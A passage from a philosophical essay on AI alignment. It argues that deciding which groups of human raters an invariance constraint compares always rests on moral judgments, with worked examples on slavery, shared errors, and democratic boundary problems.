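The rule closest to the proposal's purpose is to choose groups that differ in their biases but not in their ability to recognise moral truth. If two witnesses with opposite grudges give the same account of a fight, the grudges can't easily explain their agreement. Similarly, a verdict shared by groups with unrelated prejudices probably doesn't come from any of those prejudices.

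This can be written as a simple equation:

approval in group g = t + b_g

Here t is the approval rate that would result from the raters' moral insight alone, and b_g is the number of percentage points that bias adds or subtracts in group g. The rule requires t to be the same in every group and the biases to differ. Approval in two groups then differs by b₁ − b₂, so a bias that affects only one of them creates a gap between them. If two groups approve equally, their biases must be equal, and when the biases have unrelated causes, the most likely explanation is that both are near zero.

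Lin and colleagues' conditions for useful side information have nearly the same structure. Knowing the group should add no information once the stable features are known, and for each spurious feature, some division into groups should expose it. The argument gives a good reason to trust the verdicts that pass, but no reason to distrust the ones that fail. If t is 90 and bias lowers approval by 60 points in one group only, the developer sees 90% and 30% and discards a verdict that unbiased raters would overwhelmingly support.

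For the reply about a lynching tree, this rule gives a different result from a simple division by race. If Black raters recognised the reference more often than white raters did, the two groups had unequal insight, and race was the wrong way to divide raters for that verdict. A developer could check by asking raters what the phrase means. Suppose all the Black raters know it but only 45% of the white raters do, and that 70% of the white raters who know it call the reply unsafe, compared with 8% of those who don't. The overall rate for white raters is then 0.45 × 70 + 0.55 × 8 ≈ 36%, which matches the real figure. Among raters who know the phrase, 70% of each group call the reply unsafe, so the verdict holds. If the real gap remained among raters who know the phrase, ignorance would not explain it.

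### Slaveholders and abolitionists

Slavery is a hard test for the rule because nearly everyone now knows the answer. In this example, a developer in the United States before the Civil War treats slaveholders and abolitionists as two environments. The percentages are invented, and the tolerance is 10 points.

| Verdict | Slaveholders who agree | Abolitionists who agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
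| Slavery is wrong | 5% | 100% | removed |
| Slavery is acceptable | 95% | 0% | removed |
| Starving an enslaved person is wrong | 95% | 100% | retained |

The constraint removes both the verdict that slavery is wrong and the opposite verdict, so the model learns neither to condemn slavery nor to defend it. It leaves only a rule about feeding enslaved people. An owner could ask about rations and get careful advice from a model that was never trained to treat owning people as wrong.

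Either side of the dispute over slavery could use the requirement of equal insight to exclude the other. If we leave out slaveholders because their position distorts their judgment, the verdict that slavery is wrong holds. But a slaveholder could use the same rule to leave out abolitionists. Defenders of slavery did call them fanatics who knew nothing of plantation life. If only slaveholders are left as raters, the verdict that slavery is acceptable can hold across both rich and poor owners, or across owners in different states.

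The ratings don't show which group is right. For the verdict that slavery is wrong, t could be 100, with bias lowering the percentage by 95 points among slaveholders, or t could be 5, with bias raising it by 95 points among abolitionists. Both explanations fit the percentages exactly, just as two opposite accounts fitted the same pooled data in the digit experiments. To exclude the slaveholders as biased, the developer must already know which group's ratings are distorted, and the obvious way to find that out depends on knowing that slavery is wrong.

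Adding enslaved people as a third group does not save the verdict, although any sensible inquiry would start with them. Their agreement with the abolitionists would make the verdict far more credible to a person weighing evidence, but an invariance constraint requires the verdict to hold in every group. As long as the slaveholders remain a group, their 5% is enough to remove the verdict.

### Signs of bias that are not moral

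A defender of the rule can reply that we don't need a view about slavery to see that slaveholders were biased. They made money from slavery, and many believed false things about the people they enslaved. Courts similarly disqualify a judge who owns shares in a company from hearing a case against it, without first deciding who ought to win. If self-interest and factual ignorance identify bias, a developer could select raters by these signs without consulting any moral opinion.

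This reply answers much of the objection. Much of the defence of slavery rested on claims about the intelligence and natural character of Black people, and evidence can refute those claims without any moral premise. If a rater's verdict changes when the facts are corrected, the earlier verdict depended on the error. Also, the principle that people are poor judges in their own case is much less controversial than the claim that slavery is wrong. A slaveholder would have insisted on it in a lawsuit with a neighbour over a horse. A developer who applies that principle to slaveholders is therefore not just assuming that slavery is wrong.

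Excluding raters who have a personal stake removes too many people, though. Enslaved people had more at stake in the verdict on slavery than anyone, so a developer who applied this rule would exclude them along with their owners. Surely an interest in one's own freedom gives a person insight, while an interest in profit distorts judgment. But the developer would have to make a moral judgment to separate the two interests, because the amount at stake doesn't distinguish them.

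Excluding raters who have an interest in the verdict also misses some people. Most white families in the South owned no slaves, and many of them supported slavery anyway. If they count as disinterested, they stay in the pool, and the verdict against slavery can still fail to hold across groups. Perhaps they had an indirect interest in a social order that ranked them above Black people, but if status counts as an interest, abolitionists who enjoyed their reputation for virtue had one too. Nagel remarks that moral answers nearly always affect someone's interests, so counting interests this broadly would probably leave few raters.

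A developer who chooses raters by their knowledge must also decide which facts matter. A plantation owner knew more about the price of cotton, the organisation of field labour and the law of slavery than a minister in Boston. The minister might have known more about what enslaved people suffered, from talking with those who had escaped. The developer can count the minister as better informed only by assuming that the suffering matters more to the verdict than the price of cotton. That is a moral premise, even though almost everyone accepts some version of it.

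Inconsistency is another possible sign. Many Americans who accepted slavery at home condemned the enslavement of American sailors in North Africa, the kind of double standard the Golden Rule is meant to expose. A defender of slavery would have answered that race made the cases different. Facts could refute that answer where it relied on false claims about Black people's abilities, but not where it relied on the bare claim that white people matter more.

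Bias also doesn't make a verdict false. An enslaved woman who says slavery is wrong has a great deal to gain from being believed, and she is right. A developer can use signs of bias to identify weaker evidence and weight raters accordingly, but not to determine whether a verdict is true.

These signs are most useful when the disputed verdict depends on facts or money. They help much less with the disputes over burning the flag or eating pork. Conservatives and liberals can both know what happens when a flag burns and have nothing to gain from the answer. If they still disagree, the developer has no non-moral sign that either side is biased. The rule then classifies neither as distorted, and the constraint removes the verdict even though one side may be correct.

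### Errors that every rater shares

Even if the rule works perfectly and the developer finds groups with equal insight and very different biases, it will not catch an error common to all of them. If every group has the same bias b, approval is t + b in each group and the difference between groups is zero. If all raters accept a false verdict, approval is 100% in every group, so no way of dividing human raters can remove the error.

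Adding people who don't share the error would expose it, but such people may not exist or may be out of reach. Few surviving ancient writers condemned slavery as an institution. A developer in the ancient Mediterranean who recruited only free citizens, from as many cities as possible, might have found that raters from every city judged slavery acceptable. Including enslaved people could have changed the result, which is a strong reason to recruit beyond the usual pool. But we can't recruit people from the future who would be shocked by something we now take for granted.

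The Moral Machine may be an example. Every group of survey respondents preferred to spare humans over pets, and they may well be right. But all the respondents were human, so no way of dividing them into groups can show whether the preference is a shared prejudice. Humans could represent animals, and Arrhenius mentions proxies as an option for future generations, who also can't vote on what affects them. But the proxies would still be living humans, and someone would have to decide what they should ask for.

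Some shared errors show up if the developer varies the question instead of the rater. If people in every country approve of a policy when it is described as saving 200 of 600 lives but reject it when it is described as one under which 400 die, their approval depends on the wording. The developer would find this by dividing the judgments by wording, but not by dividing the raters by nation. Even then, somebody has to decide that the two wordings describe the same choice. Comparing ratings can't reveal an error that doesn't vary with the wording, the rater or anything else on record, so people can find it only by arguing about the verdict itself.

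### A fair procedure, or many partitions at once

Since thoughtful people disagree about how to divide raters, a developer might let a citizens' assembly decide, ask the raters themselves, or pick a division at random. People often accept an outcome they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. In the peacebuilding project, the organisers named the three sides before anyone voted. If the participants had chosen the groups, they might have separated religious from secular Israelis, or Gaza from the West Bank.

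The boundary problem arises again here because someone has to select the assembly. A random draw avoids this but needs a list of partitions to draw from. Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let each society decide who counts as its people, even if it excluded some by religion, sex or race. As Song recounts, Robert Dahl found this absurd. By Schumpeter's standard, Britain was arguably already a democracy in the late eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the exclusion of Black people in the American South did not make the South less democratic.

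Song and Arrhenius both answer Whelan by pointing to the values that make people want democracy. A procedure can't select its own participants, but those values can guide the selection. If voting matters because people are moral equals, then excluding citizens by race is wrong, and no prior vote is needed to establish that. This seems a good answer to Whelan, but it means that a fair procedure starts from a moral judgment about equality. That judgment doesn't settle everything, since Song uses it to defend the boundaries of the state, while Arrhenius thinks democratic ideals support including everyone affected, wherever they live.

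The alternative is to report the results under many partitions instead of choosing one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that any claim to represent human preferences must state whose preferences define success. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures matches the overall 50% but is wrong about both groups. Reporting each group separately exposes the error, though estimates for finer groups are less certain because they rest on fewer people. For the Moral Machine, this approach would have meant reporting results by income, religion and legal institutions as well as by the three regions, so readers could have seen which preferences depend on the grouping.

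That is good practice for a study, but a developer who trains a single model must still decide which verdicts to use. Counting how many partitions a verdict passes doesn't avoid the decision. In the invented example with equal cells, Verdict 1 holds by nation and fails by religion, and Verdict 2 does the reverse, so each passes one of two partitions. If we add partitions by language and region that coincide exactly with nation, Verdict 1 passes three of four and Verdict 2 only one, even though no rater has changed an opinion and the new partitions add no information. To prevent this, someone must decide which partitions are different enough to count separately and how much weight each deserves.

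### Value-laden and arbitrary choices

A choice is arbitrary if there is no relevant reason to make it rather than another. It is value-laden if the reason for it includes a judgment about what is good or right. People often confuse the two by calling a moral premise arbitrary when they merely reject it. In Arrhenius's example, a referendum in Northern Ireland could endorse the union with Great Britain, and an Irish nationalist would dismiss the result by calling the boundary arbitrary. But a unionist has reasons for the boundary, though the nationalist thinks they are bad ones.

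The arguments against the six rules show that choosing groups by any of them involves a value judgment. They can't prove that a seventh rule would fail too, but there is a more general reason to expect it. An invariance constraint treats differences between the chosen groups as something a model should not learn. Anyone who recommends a partition because it leads to better verdicts must therefore believe that those differences are poor guides to right and wrong, or at least that giving no verdict is better than taking a side. That is a belief about what counts as moral evidence, so it can't come from the ratings alone.

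A developer can avoid such beliefs by dividing raters by the first letter of their surnames. That partition requires no moral judgment, and for the same reason nobody has reason to trust the verdicts it selects. Cost and statistical power are real reasons to use few axes, and they explain why the DICES researchers did so, but they don't show that the verdicts such a partition retains are sounder than those it removes.

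Some ways of choosing the groups are still better than others. Most people, including slaveholders, accept that judges and jurors shouldn't decide cases in which they have a stake, and the same principle supports excluding slaveholders because they profit from slavery. No comparable principle supports excluding abolitionists because they are troublesome. The moral premise needed to choose the groups can also be weaker and more widely accepted than the disputed verdict, in which case the choice can support the verdict without assuming it.

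Shared values don't always settle which groups to use. Arrhenius points out that the unionist and the nationalist may both be committed democrats, but that commitment alone doesn't settle whether to count votes in Northern Ireland, the United Kingdom or the whole of Ireland. A developer may likewise have good reasons to reject every partition except nation and religion but no reason to prefer one of those two, so the choice between them would be arbitrary.
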